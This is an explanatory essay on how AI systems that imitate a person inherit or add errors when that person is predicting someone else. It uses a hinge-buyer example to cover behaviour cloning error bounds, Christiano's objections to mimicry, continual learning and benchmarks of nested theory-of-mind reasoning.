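# When an AI predicts a person who is predicting someone else: what happens to the inner model

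## What does it mean for an AI to predict a person who is predicting someone else?

Engineers can train an AI system to do what a particular person would do in the same position. A company might train one on the replies of its best support agent, or on the decisions of an experienced trader. The person's choice often depends on a guess about somebody else, as when the trader guesses what other traders will pay. An AI that copies this person must also copy the effect of the guess, so it scores well by matching the guess even when the person guessed wrong.

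Suppose Hana buys hinges for a furniture maker from a supplier named Tom. She is considering a low offer, which would save money if Tom accepts it. But if he takes offence, she may spend weeks looking for hinges elsewhere, so she has to predict how he will react before she names a price. Her employer trains an AI on her past emails and offers so that it will make the offers she would make. Hana is the *planner*, the person whose decisions the AI learns to predict or copy. Tom is the *third party*, whose behaviour the planner tries to predict. The AI is the *imitator*.

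"The chance that Tom accepts" can now mean several things:

- how Tom behaves, that is, how often he would in fact say yes to an offer like this one;
- what Hana expects of Tom, which she has pieced together from old deals and his tone on the phone;
- what the AI expects Hana to expect.

Saying that an AI "expects" something is shorthand. The AI may have no internal number for Tom, and its offers may only vary as they would if it were tracking Hana's view of him. If the AI does have a model of Hana that contains her model of Tom, that is called a *nested model*.

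Suppose Hana believes Tom is desperate for orders when his order book is full. An AI that imitates her faithfully makes the low offer she would have made, and Tom walks away. This is an *inherited error*, in which the imitator reproduces the planner's mistake about a third party. Now suppose Hana knows Tom is busy and would have offered a fair price, but the AI mistakes her past low offers for a habit and makes another one. This is a *copying error*, a mistake about what the planner thinks or would do. Tom sees the same bad offer in both cases, but giving the AI more of Hana's emails should reduce the copying error and not the inherited one.

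### What the training rewards

*Imitation by prediction* means adjusting a model until it gives high probability to whatever the person did next. Language models learn this way from text, one word at a time, and a model that learned from Hana's correspondence would predict what she writes after Tom says he can go no lower. Centaur, for example, is a language model that psychologists adapted to predict volunteers in experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), they further trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training penalised wrong predictions only for the person's responses, not for the rest of the text.

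*Behaviour cloning* is the name for the same idea in robotics and control. It is supervised learning on pairs of a situation and the action a demonstrator took in it. For Hana, the situation might be Tom's quote and the stock left in the warehouse, and the action is her offer. In the usual version, training minimises −Σ log p(action | situation), summed over the demonstrations. Tom's answer enters that sum only as part of the situation for Hana's next move. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. Hana violates that assumption when she misreads Tom, and no term in the formula depends on whether she read him correctly.

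*Outcome training* uses what actually happened or was achieved. The AI makes an offer, Tom accepts or refuses, and the AI gets a reward if the deal is good. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Hana's opinion of Tom plays no part in the training, and neither does anything she cared about that the reward omits. An AI rewarded only for low prices may push Tom's prices down until he stops supplying hinges.

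The model in *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent thing to an AI Hana. In the study, 591 people each worked through several of twelve decision tasks, making 261,551 valid decisions in all. The researchers trained the model to predict a person's choices in a new task from that person's choices in another. Three of the tasks were social, including a public goods game, in which how much a player contributes may well depend on what she expects the others to contribute. The training scored the model only on actions, so nobody measured whether it got those expectations right.

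The model beat both Centaur and off-the-shelf models on people it had not seen in training, but its lead was small when the tasks involved other people. When both the known and the new task were social, it scored 1.127 on a penalty that falls as predictions improve, against 1.136 for an untuned 14-billion-parameter model. For tasks that resemble a choice between slot machines, the scores were 0.799 and 0.907. The smaller lead on social tasks is a hint at most, because social choices may just be noisier.

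A model can also predict Hana's offers without any nested model if she always opens a little below last year's price. Critics of Centaur suspected that it mostly extrapolates from a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on smaller models with the same training. When they blanked out what the volunteers had seen and what feedback they had received, 75.7% of the learned information was lost, so the models were using the situation as well as past choices. The result doesn't show whether the models represent what a volunteer believes about another player, and Oh and Gobet say that such models don't explain how a choice comes about.

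### Beliefs about beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including their false beliefs. Suppose the price of steel fell this morning while Tom was on a plane. If Hana has theory of mind, she will expect him to quote yesterday's price when he lands.

The *order* of a question is the number of belief layers in it. When predicting Tom, Hana has to answer a first-order question: "Does Tom think Hana has another supplier?" When predicting Hana, the imitator has to answer a second-order one: "Does Hana think that Tom thinks she has another supplier?" In general, an imitator that works by modelling the planner's beliefs faces a question one order higher than the planner does.

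Economists use a related scheme, *level-k reasoning*, to describe players in games. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other players, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. If Hana is a level-2 player, she assumes that Tom pads his quote because he thinks she haggles by reflex.

The standard illustration is a guessing game played in classrooms by groups of 15 to 18 (Nagel, 1995, *Unraveling in Guessing Games*). Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to p times the average wins. Level 0 is 50, the middle of the range, and level k, which takes k steps of reasoning, is 50 × pᵏ. When p is one half, the levels run 50, 25, 12.5 and so on towards zero, the only stable choice if everyone reasons perfectly. But in the first round of games with p below one, nearly half the choices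 were close to level 1 or 2, and at most a tenth reached level 3 or beyond. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys many later experiments and also finds that most people reason one to three steps.

Nagel's results also show how an AI could inherit a person's error. With p at one half, the average first-round choice was 27.05, so the best choice was about 13.5. A player who chose 25 acted as though the others would average 50. An AI that learned to copy this player perfectly would also choose 25 and lose for the same reason. A system that learned from which numbers won would settle near 13 or 14. The fully rational choice of zero would do no better than 25, because it also rests on a wrong model of the other players.

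### Christiano's objections to asking what a human would do

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), raised an early version of this worry in *The steering problem* (2014). He asks whether someone with black-box access to human-level abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. One candidate is a program that predicts what a helpful human would do and then does it. Of Christiano's several objections, the most important for Hana and Tom is that "making accurate predictions about a human is itself a superhuman skill". If Alice does what she thinks Bob would do, the result can be worse than if she had used her own judgement, however smart Bob is.

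A trainee buyer told to negotiate as Hana would can copy her blunt opening, but he lacks her sense of when Tom is bluffing. He may well do worse with half of her method than with his own. Making Hana cleverer would not help him, because he is limited by how well he understands her. Christiano's example has only two people, and adding Tom makes the prediction less direct. An AI that could have predicted whether Tom will accept must instead predict what Hana would think of Tom, and it has to infer her view of him from the offers she made based on it.

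The objection shows that imitation *can* do worse, not that it usually does. It applies when Bob's choices are hard for Alice to foresee and a half-right copy does harm. In a later essay, *Against mimicry*, Christiano plays down a related complaint, that predicting people is a roundabout way to solve the problems people solve. He replies that a predictor may use any tool, and that a planning algorithm can help to predict what plan a human will follow. Similarly, an imitator could make its own forecast of Tom and use it as evidence about Hana's forecast. That seems right, but the AI would still have to work out where Hana would see Tom differently, and then adopt her view over its own.

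Christiano also objects that a program that imitates a person can never be more useful than a simulation of that person. His example is an AI that runs an academic conference by imitating successful organisers. It can never do better than they do, and realistically it will do worse unless someone tells it which features of their work matter and why. This limit applies to what the system does; some researchers expect strong predictors to come to know more than the people they predict. *Against mimicry* suggests partly getting around the limit by imitating a human who already has AI help. If Hana gets a tool that estimates how busy Tom is, and the AI learns from Hana as she uses it, the limit becomes what Hana can do with the tool.

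His remaining objection is that imperfect prediction may perform very badly. *Against mimicry* describes a human who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does. The human never succeeds that slowly but does fail one time in twenty, so on many natural definitions of the best imitation, the best robot fails every time. The same problem could arise with a buyer. Suppose Hana usually settles a price by listening for Tom's hesitation on the phone, but occasionally gives up and pays his list price. An AI that cannot hear the call can reproduce her behavior only when she gives up and pays the list price.

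Small errors can also accumulate. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes how one-step errors lead a system into situations where it performs poorly. An AI that writes slightly colder emails than Hana does gets colder replies from Tom, and soon it is in a quarrel that Hana never had, so it has no example from her to imitate. Imitation can still work well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, repeats the warning that low imitation error does not guarantee success, but it also reports tasks that systems learned from human demonstrations and that rival reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

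### Why pure imitation is a limiting case

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in large collections of text, which teaches it to imitate everyone who wrote them. They then use *post-training* to reward answers that follow instructions, please raters or are correct, so today's assistants are not pure imitators of anybody.

The second stage, post-training, usually makes models worse at predicting human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested three families of open models on nearly 26 million responses from behavioural experiments, and the post-trained versions almost always predicted people less well than their base models did. The average effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But Centaur, which was further trained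 on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training set.

The gap is wider for bargaining. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The base version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained version predicted better in one-shot games and in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. In the bargaining and negotiation games, the human decided whether to accept an offer, so those results show how well a model predicts someone in Tom's position, but not how well it would predict Hana's prediction of him.

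An assistant told to imitate Hana therefore behaves partly like her, partly like the many people whose writing it learned from, and partly in whatever way its post-training rewarded. Describing her in the prompt does little to make it act more like her. When Binz and colleagues gave models facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire scores, predictions of that individual barely changed. Her old emails would probably help more, since the gains that Asano and colleagues found depended on including the right person's past choices in the prompt.

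## At which steps can accuracy be lost, and how much?

Suppose a low offer is worth 10 to Hana's firm if Tom accepts it and 0 if he refuses, while a high offer, which he always accepts, is worth 5. Tom would accept the low offer with probability 0.7, so it is worth 7 on average and Hana should make it. But she believes the probability is 0.4 and values the low offer at only 4. Because of this mistake she makes the high offer, and her firm gets 2 less than the low offer would have earned on average.

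Suppose an AI copies Hana and matches her choice 90% of the time, making the low offer otherwise. It averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2, slightly more than Hana's 5, because when it mispredicts her, it avoids the worse offer she makes by misjudging Tom.

If Hana had believed 0.6, she would still have been wrong about Tom, but she would have made the low offer and averaged the full 7. The same imitator would then average 6.8.

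| Hana's belief | Her offer | Her average | The imitator's average | Lost through her belief | Lost through copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | high | 5 | 5.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | low | 7 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

So you can't calculate the damage by adding the size of Hana's error to the size of the imitator's. Hana loses nothing when she is wrong by 0.1 and loses 2 when she is wrong by 0.3, because all that matters is which side of 0.5 her belief falls on. The imitator is 90% accurate in both rows, yet its errors help in one and hurt in the other. Finding out which row applies requires checking how Tom really behaves.

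Copying badly also helps here because there are only two options, so an imitator that doesn't choose the worse one must choose the better one. A real buyer chooses among dozens of prices, and an imitator that misses Hana's price may choose one that insults Tom.

### How much the two errors can cost together

The loss of accuracy has a general limit, and stating it requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The *total variation distance* between distributions P and Q is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the possible outcomes. It equals the amount of probability you would have to move to turn P into Q. Suppose Tom accepts with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3, but Hana believes these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. She would have to move 0.3 from "refuses" to "accepts" to match the true probabilities, so the distance is 0.3.

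Dividing the payoffs by 10 rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. Moving probability d from some outcomes to others then changes an average payoff by at most d. Both steps of the proof use this fact.

If Hana's belief about Tom is wrong, the offer she makes can be worse than the best offer by at most 2 × TV(p, q), where p is the truth about Tom, q is her belief, and TV is the total variation distance. She may undervalue the best offer by up to TV(p, q) and overvalue her own by up to the same amount, and she chose her own because it looked at least as good as the best one.

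*Loss from imperfect copying.* Given the truth about Tom, each offer has a true average payoff between 0 and 1. Hana's policy is the set of probabilities with which she makes each offer, and the imitator has a policy too. The distance between the two policies is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one into the other. Because the payoffs of any two offers differ by at most 1, the average payoffs of the two policies differ by at most that distance.

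Together these give:

imitator's loss ≤ 2 × TV(p, q) + TV(Hana's policy, imitator's policy)

With a belief of 0.4 and a 90% match, the limit on the loss is 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, or 7 on the original scale. The actual loss is 7 − 5.2 = 1.8. The bound holds in the worst case but is a poor estimate of the usual loss. Even so, no better proof could lower the factor of two. Suppose one option pays 1 if Tom accepts and the other pays 1 if he refuses. His chance of accepting is 0.7, but Hana puts it just under 0.5. She bets on refusal and averages 0.3 when she could have averaged 0.7, so an error of 0.2 in her belief leads to a loss of 0.4.

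The copying step assumes that Tom reacts to an offer the same way whoever sends it. If he would accept a low price from Hana, whom he has known for years, but not from a program, the imitator has a further loss that neither term covers.

### Errors over many rounds

Negotiations usually take more than one offer, so an imitator's small errors can accumulate. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the number of steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates this result, saying that an error rate of ε per step can lead to a loss on the order of εH² over H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

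Suppose the imitator acts differently from Hana in 1% of rounds, and each mistake starts a quarrel that ruins that round and all later ones. The imitator then loses about 2 rounds on average over 20 rounds, and about 7 over 40. If Tom forgave every mistake immediately, it would lose an average of 0.2 rounds over 20 and 0.4 over 40.

The same growth appears when total variation measures the copying error. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) covers tasks with no fixed end, in which a payoff one step later counts γ times as much. If each payoff lies between −R and R, the expert's and the imitator's total payoffs differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average distance between their policies. This bound is 100 times larger at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, where only the present round matters and the formula reduces to the copying step above.

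For a long time, researchers took the square to be the price of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it often isn't. They studied behaviour cloning with its usual logarithmic penalty. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the expert's policy is one of the candidates the model can represent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

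loss ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is now the largest total payoff, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrated negotiations. The number of rounds appears nowhere. It can still enter through R, if every round brings its own profit, or through N, if the imitator needs a separate rule for each round. With one shared rule and a profit in every round, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds and not to its square.

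The proof counts the negotiations in which the imitator and the expert would disagree at least once, rather than the rounds in which they disagree. The two are in the same situation until their first disagreement, so the count is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's. This avoids the extra error usually added because the imitator can reach unfamiliar situations. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but the logarithmic penalty can make ε small enough to cancel part of the bound's growth.

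Foster and colleagues also tested this on neural networks that copied other neural networks. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complicated expert. These experiments measured only the copying error, and none of the experts had to predict another person.

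Hana probably doesn't meet the conditions, because her offers vary from day to day. Foster and colleagues proved that for such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the number of rounds, even with only two candidate policies, when every round brings its own profit. This growth disappears when the whole negotiation ends in one deal with a capped value, so haggling over a single price is safer to imitate than managing a supplier for years.

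Probably no model can represent Hana exactly, either. If the best candidate still errs at rate ε, the simplest form of behaviour cloning can lose R × H × ε, however many of her emails it is trained on. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, for models that predict text, the data contain enough information to avoid this growth with H, but efficient algorithms can remove only some of it. Accuracy can also be lost when the recorded actions are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a case in which two policies that look equally alike in the noisy records can differ in their true behaviour by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

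Errors can grow faster when a model predicts a robot than when it predicts a buyer. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors seem to grow more mildly when actions come from a fixed list, but in continuous movement they can grow exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. A buyer's emails and prices are closer to the fixed list. For continuous movement, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case of 2ᴴ over H steps, which is 4,096 for 12 steps. Predicting each action from earlier states, up to k steps back, lowers this to roughly (k + 1)^(H/k), or 125 when k is 4.

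### Copies of copies

A company might train one AI on Hana, then a cheaper AI on the first one's output, and so on. If each policy is within distance d of the one it copies, the kth copy is at most k × d from Hana, because at worst the distances add up.

In the example with two offers, suppose each copy matches the one before it 90% of the time and errs equally in both directions. The second copy agrees with Hana 82% of the time, the third about 76% and the tenth about 55%. The tenth copy earns an average of 5.89 if Hana believed 0.4, and 6.11 if she believed 0.6. Both figures are close to the 6 that a coin toss would earn, because the tenth copy's choice barely depends on hers. Real errors would probably be less balanced. If every copy erred slightly more often towards high offers, later copies would drift towards high offers instead of towards a coin toss.

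### What Hana's offers can reveal about Tom

An AI that sees only Hana's offers cannot learn more about Tom from them than Hana knew. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, states this precisely. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Let T be Tom's situation, K what Hana knows, and A her offers. Her offers depend on Tom's situation only through what she knows, and anything else that affects them, such as her mood, is unrelated to it. Once K is known, A therefore adds no information about T, so K and A together contain exactly as much information about T as K alone. They also contain at least as much as A alone, so A contains at most as much information about T as K does.

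Suppose Tom is equally likely to be busy or idle, so there is one bit to learn, and Hana judges correctly from his voice 80% of the time. Her impression carries 0.28 bits about him. If she acts on it 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, her offers carry 0.17 bits. If an imitator matches her offers 90% of the time, its offers carry 0.11 bits.

The inequality limits information, which is different from accuracy. If Hana misjudged Tom 80% of the time, her offers would carry as much information about him as if she were right 80% of the time, and anyone who noticed could predict him well by assuming the opposite of what she thinks. Training an imitator to make her offers doesn't reward it for correcting her in this way.

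The limit also applies only to what an AI can learn about Tom from her offers. The emails usually include his replies, and the AI may learn about him from those or from other people's writing.

### What Hana saw and the AI did not

Hana often has evidence that never reaches the training data. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano lists this among the objections that seem less serious than they first look, because the AI can predict what the person would do given the inputs that the AI has. That task is well defined, but an AI can do it perfectly and still lose money.

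Suppose that on 70% of days Tom is short of orders and will accept the low offer, and on the other 30% he will refuse it. Hana can always hear on the phone which kind of day it is, so she makes the low offer when he will accept it and the high one when he won't. She averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. An imitator that cannot hear the call can predict only that she makes the low offer 70% of the time. If it picks offers at random with her frequencies, it averages 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4.

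Of the 2.1 the imitator loses, 1.5 comes from not hearing the call, since nobody without that information could average more than 7. It loses the other 0.6 because it makes each offer as often as Hana does, but without the information she used to choose between them. An AI that always made the low offer would average 7, whether it chose that policy by reasoning about Tom or by always taking Hana's most likely action. But no amount of extra email would reveal a mistake in the imitator's predictions, because its probabilities are exactly right given what it can see.

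*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It studies how well a system can copy an expert when the system sees only part of the situation, using simulated bodies such as a walking figure, a humanoid and a dog. Behaviour cloning did reasonably well on the walking figure but badly on the humanoid and the dog, and its losses rose steeply with the length of the task. Asking the expert for corrections during practice reduced this growth. The losses probably grew because the system could not represent the expert's policy, rather than because it had too few examples, since Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the system could represent the policy. However, the experts in this study were controlling bodies, not predicting people.

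It also mentions a "latching effect", in which an imitator repeats itself because it treats its own past actions as evidence. In the training data, a low offer from Hana is a sign that she heard Tom was short of orders. When the imitator makes a low offer at random, it treats its own email as the same sign and keeps bargaining hard, even though it has no information about Tom's orders.

### What Hana learns later

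Even an imitator that has all of Hana's evidence copies her as she was on a certain date. Suppose she believed Tom had a 0.6 chance of accepting a low offer, and was earning 7 with low offers. Then Tom's firm wins a large contract, and his chance of accepting one falls to 0.3. After a few refusals, Hana switches to high offers and earns 5. An imitator that still makes the low offer 90% of the time earns 3.2, so it now trails her by 1.8, up from 0.2 before the contract.

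*Continual learning* is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, notes that most current AI systems don't have it built in. By default, a language model doesn't remember its earlier conversations with a person.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation cannot supply this ability. He imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict a program's moves during its first million steps of learning an Atari game by trial and error. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights (its internal settings) and let it play on. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play it saw, but not to keep discovering better strategies as the program would. The program improves by changing its weights over millions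 of steps, while the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own weights.

He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, because it could search all possible programs for the one it was watching. A transformer can only find the closest match among its own possible settings. He thinks that, in practice, the way to find out what a large learning algorithm will become is to run it, which is no longer imitation. He expects language models to be good at imitating a person named Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect them to imitate how Joe changes, at least not well enough to follow him through years of building a field that is missing from the training data.

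Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a language model can write notes to itself and read them back, so its reasoning isn't limited to what the network can do in one pass, and that its stored record of a long text can do some of what changing its weights would do. Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He proposed training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it couldn't build on what they teach, but nobody had run the experiment. The commenter agreed that models of the time would fail but thought that larger ones, with reinforcement learning, might succeed.

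Another reader blamed the transformer rather than imitation, since a network with a large, changing memory could in principle learn over the long term. A third had trained a small network of that kind, on runs of 50 steps, to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a real but tiny counterexample to the broadest reading of Byrnes's title. Another commenter cited published systems that seemed to learn how to learn from a teacher, but conceded after some argument that the graph in dispute did not show the student beating the best play it had seen.

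Byrnes's argument is strongest when a person develops new ways of thinking over months or years. Much of what Hana learns about Tom is simpler, such as the news that his order book is full, and Byrnes himself distinguishes acquiring knowledge from keeping track of what is going on. An imitator can get the news by reading the latest emails. It must also predict how Hana would respond to it, for example whether she gives up on low offers after one refusal or after five. If her old emails include similar episodes, it can learn that too, and the imitator in the example would lose much less than 1.8. It would become less accurate if she came to understand her suppliers in a way that none of her earlier emails reflect.

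### When the closest copy is the worst one

All of these losses come from failing to match the planner, but an imitator can also go wrong by trying to match her as closely as possible. Christiano's block-stacking robot can match the person's 5% of failures but not the quick successes, so trying to match the person can lead it to copy the failures.

A finished stack scores 1 and a collapse scores 0. A robot that always drops the blocks does the same thing as the person in 5% of attempts, so its total variation distance from the person is 0.95. A robot that always stacks them slowly never does what the person does, so its distance is 1. The robot that drops the blocks is the closer copy, but it scores 0 while the slow robot scores 1. The person averages 0.95, so the closer copy loses 0.95, the largest loss that the copying bound allows.

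Other measures of similarity give the same ranking. *Against mimicry* mentions Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. If the average is taken over what the robot does, the robot that always fails scores log 20, or about 3, while any robot that sometimes stacks slowly scores infinity, because the person never does that. Slow stacking also doesn't reduce the logarithmic penalty used in behaviour cloning, since no demonstration contains it. The robot can reduce only the part of that penalty for the failures.

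The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano thinks the sensible response is to have the AI instead maximise either the result or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces what the person intended. He calls this the only response "we really understand at the moment", though he would still like to avoid some of the problems of maximising.

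## How many layers of belief can current models follow?

An AI that models Hana's beliefs about Tom may make a copying error if it mixes up two layers of belief. Researchers have mostly used short stories about who saw what to test how well models keep these layers apart. The model doesn't imitate anyone in these tests, but it has to follow the same kind of nesting.

### Two early tests that disagreed

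*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on beliefs up to fourth order. In each story, five people enter a room, may move an object from one container to another, and leave one by one. In half of the stories, some of them later lie about where the object is. The questions range from where the object really is to where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. In June 2023, GPT-4 answered about 59% of them correctly. A stricter score credits an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. On that score, the models fell from nearly perfect on the plain factual question to nearly zero at fourth order.

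In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about models from the same period. They wrote seven stories about everyday matters such as infidelity and rivalry at work, and asked models and people whether statements about the characters' thoughts were true or false. At sixth order, GPT-4 got 93% right and people got 82%. They say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there, but their own statistical test showed no significant difference, and at fifth order people did significantly better, with 98% against GPT-4's 82%. The human figures also overstate how well a typical adult does, because each of 29,259 people judged a single statement and the researchers scored the majority's verdict on it.

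Some of the disagreement comes from how studies count layers and score answers. Street and colleagues count the reader as a layer, so "Hana thinks Tom is busy" is second order in their study and first order in HI-TOM. Guessing gets half of their true-or-false statements right, but only one in fifteen of HI-TOM's multiple-choice questions.

HI-TOM's answer key also looks unreliable at the depths where models did badly. Every question appears twice in the released data, with different instructions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two copies have different official answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, but for none of the first-order questions. A model that gave both copies the same answer could therefore score at most 77% at fourth order.

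### Counting events instead of layers

You and colleagues see a deeper flaw in both tests, because a question can name four people and still depend on a single fact. Suppose Hana, Tom and Tom's driver Priya agree during a call that the hinges will arrive on Monday. Priya hangs up, and Hana and Tom move the delivery to Wednesday. Then Tom hangs up, and Hana's warehouse manager tells her the delivery has to be on Friday. On which day does Hana think Tom thinks Priya thinks the hinges will arrive?

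Hana thinks Friday, because of what the manager said. She thinks Tom thinks Wednesday, because of what she and Tom agreed after Priya left. She thinks Tom thinks Priya thinks Monday, because that was the last plan the three of them made together. Each step depends on a separate event, so the question has an *effective order* of three. If all three had stayed on the line and heard the manager say Friday, that one event would have settled every step, and the effective order would be one. The question would still name three people, but anyone who knew the delivery day could answer it.

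To calculate the effective order of a question that names k people, take the chains that start with the first person: Hana, then Hana–Tom, then Hana–Tom–Priya. For each chain, find the latest event that settles what its last member believes, as seen by the people before them. If sⱼ is that event for the chain of length j, then

effective order = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

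It can't exceed k, and a question has *full effective order* when it equals k.

By this measure, only three of HI-TOM's 120 fourth-order questions, or 2.5%, need four separate events. Their average effective order is 2.07, not much above the 1.40 for second-order questions. Two other benchmarks, ToMi and ExploreToM, stop at second order, yet only 36.2% of the ToMi questions and 6.6% of the ExploreToM questions that You and colleagues checked have full effective order. In HI-TOM, 54% of the missing layers arise because a person added to the chain shared an event that had already settled a shorter chain. Another 33% arise because people saw different things but the object did not move in between. In the rest, a single claim or explicit statement settles several beliefs.

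A question can have full effective order and still be easy to guess. If the warehouse manager had moved the delivery back to Monday, the question about Priya would still depend on three events, but someone who ignored everybody's beliefs and gave the real delivery day would be right. In 85% of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches either the answer for a shorter chain or the object's real location.

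The statements that Street and colleagues call sixth order have an average effective order of 2.00, and no statement labelled above third order has an effective order as high as its label. These stories have no event logs, so You et al. used a language model to label the events. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested beliefs, the story states the nested belief outright. GPT-4's 93% score is therefore weak evidence about whether it could follow even four layers. But HI-TOM's hardest questions have about the same effective order, so effective order alone can't explain why GPT-4 did well on Street and colleagues' test and badly on HI-TOM. The answer format, the lies and the inconsistent answer key probably account for much of the gap.

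Newer models can score near the maximum on HI-TOM. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 80 questions at each order. When it reasoned step by step, it got 71% right at fourth order but only 60% at second, which is odd if extra layers make the questions harder. The paper's method, RecToM, has the model list the events and remove those that the first person in the chain could not have seen, then remove from the rest those that the second person could not have seen, and so on down the chain. People keep their old beliefs about anything they missed. The model then only has to say where the object is according to the remaining events. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 scored 100% at every order.

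### Accuracy when every layer needs its own event

For their own benchmark, HOPTOM, You and colleagues planned who would learn what before writing any stories. It has 100 interactions, each written as both a narrative and a dialogue, and each version has one question at each order from one to five. All 1,000 questions have full effective order, and the model has to answer without a list of options.

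In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered the questions without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Average accuracy was 73.5% at first order, 44.6% at second, 43.6% at third and 20.0% at fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy still fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth. The average rose slightly at fifth order, to 21.9%, possibly because a model that simply names an early location will sometimes be right. In these stories, as in the delivery example, the deepest belief goes back to one of the earliest events.

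For an AI Hana, the drop between first and second order may matter most. Asking what Hana thinks Tom thinks is a second-order question, and GPT-6 Sol answered only 62.0% of second-order questions correctly. Many of Hana's decisions require nothing beyond second-order reasoning, so weakness at fourth order might rarely affect her offers.

Models do much better when they can reason first, and better still when a program handles the nesting. You and colleagues built such a system, called HOPTRACE. The language model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records, each of which states what happened, who learned of it and who knew that they had. An ordinary program then searches the list for the latest event that settles each chain. These are the averages for the same four models:

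| Method | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| RecToM | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HOPTRACE | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Direct answer with extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HOPTRACE with extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The direct answers in the top row cover narratives and dialogues, and the next three rows cover narratives only. RecToM's scores are far below the 100% that Lei and colleagues reported on HI-TOM. Part of the difference may come from how You and colleagues adapted the method, because their version averaged only 72.0% on HI-TOM.

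As expected, the program in HOPTRACE answered all of a 90-question sample correctly when given correct records, because it applies the same rule that You and colleagues used to certify the questions. With records written by the models, it scored 73.1% on the same sample, so the models still make mistakes about who saw what. The researchers also gave the models the records and had them apply the rule themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, so they can evidently follow the rule once it is spelled out, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29.2% and 34.4% over all the narrative questions.

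HOPTRACE would be harder to use on Hana's correspondence. Its records hold definite beliefs, such as a day or a place, and cannot represent her belief that Tom will accept with probability 0.4. You and colleagues also leave out beliefs that people infer from indirect cues, and Hana learns most of what she knows about Tom from such cues.

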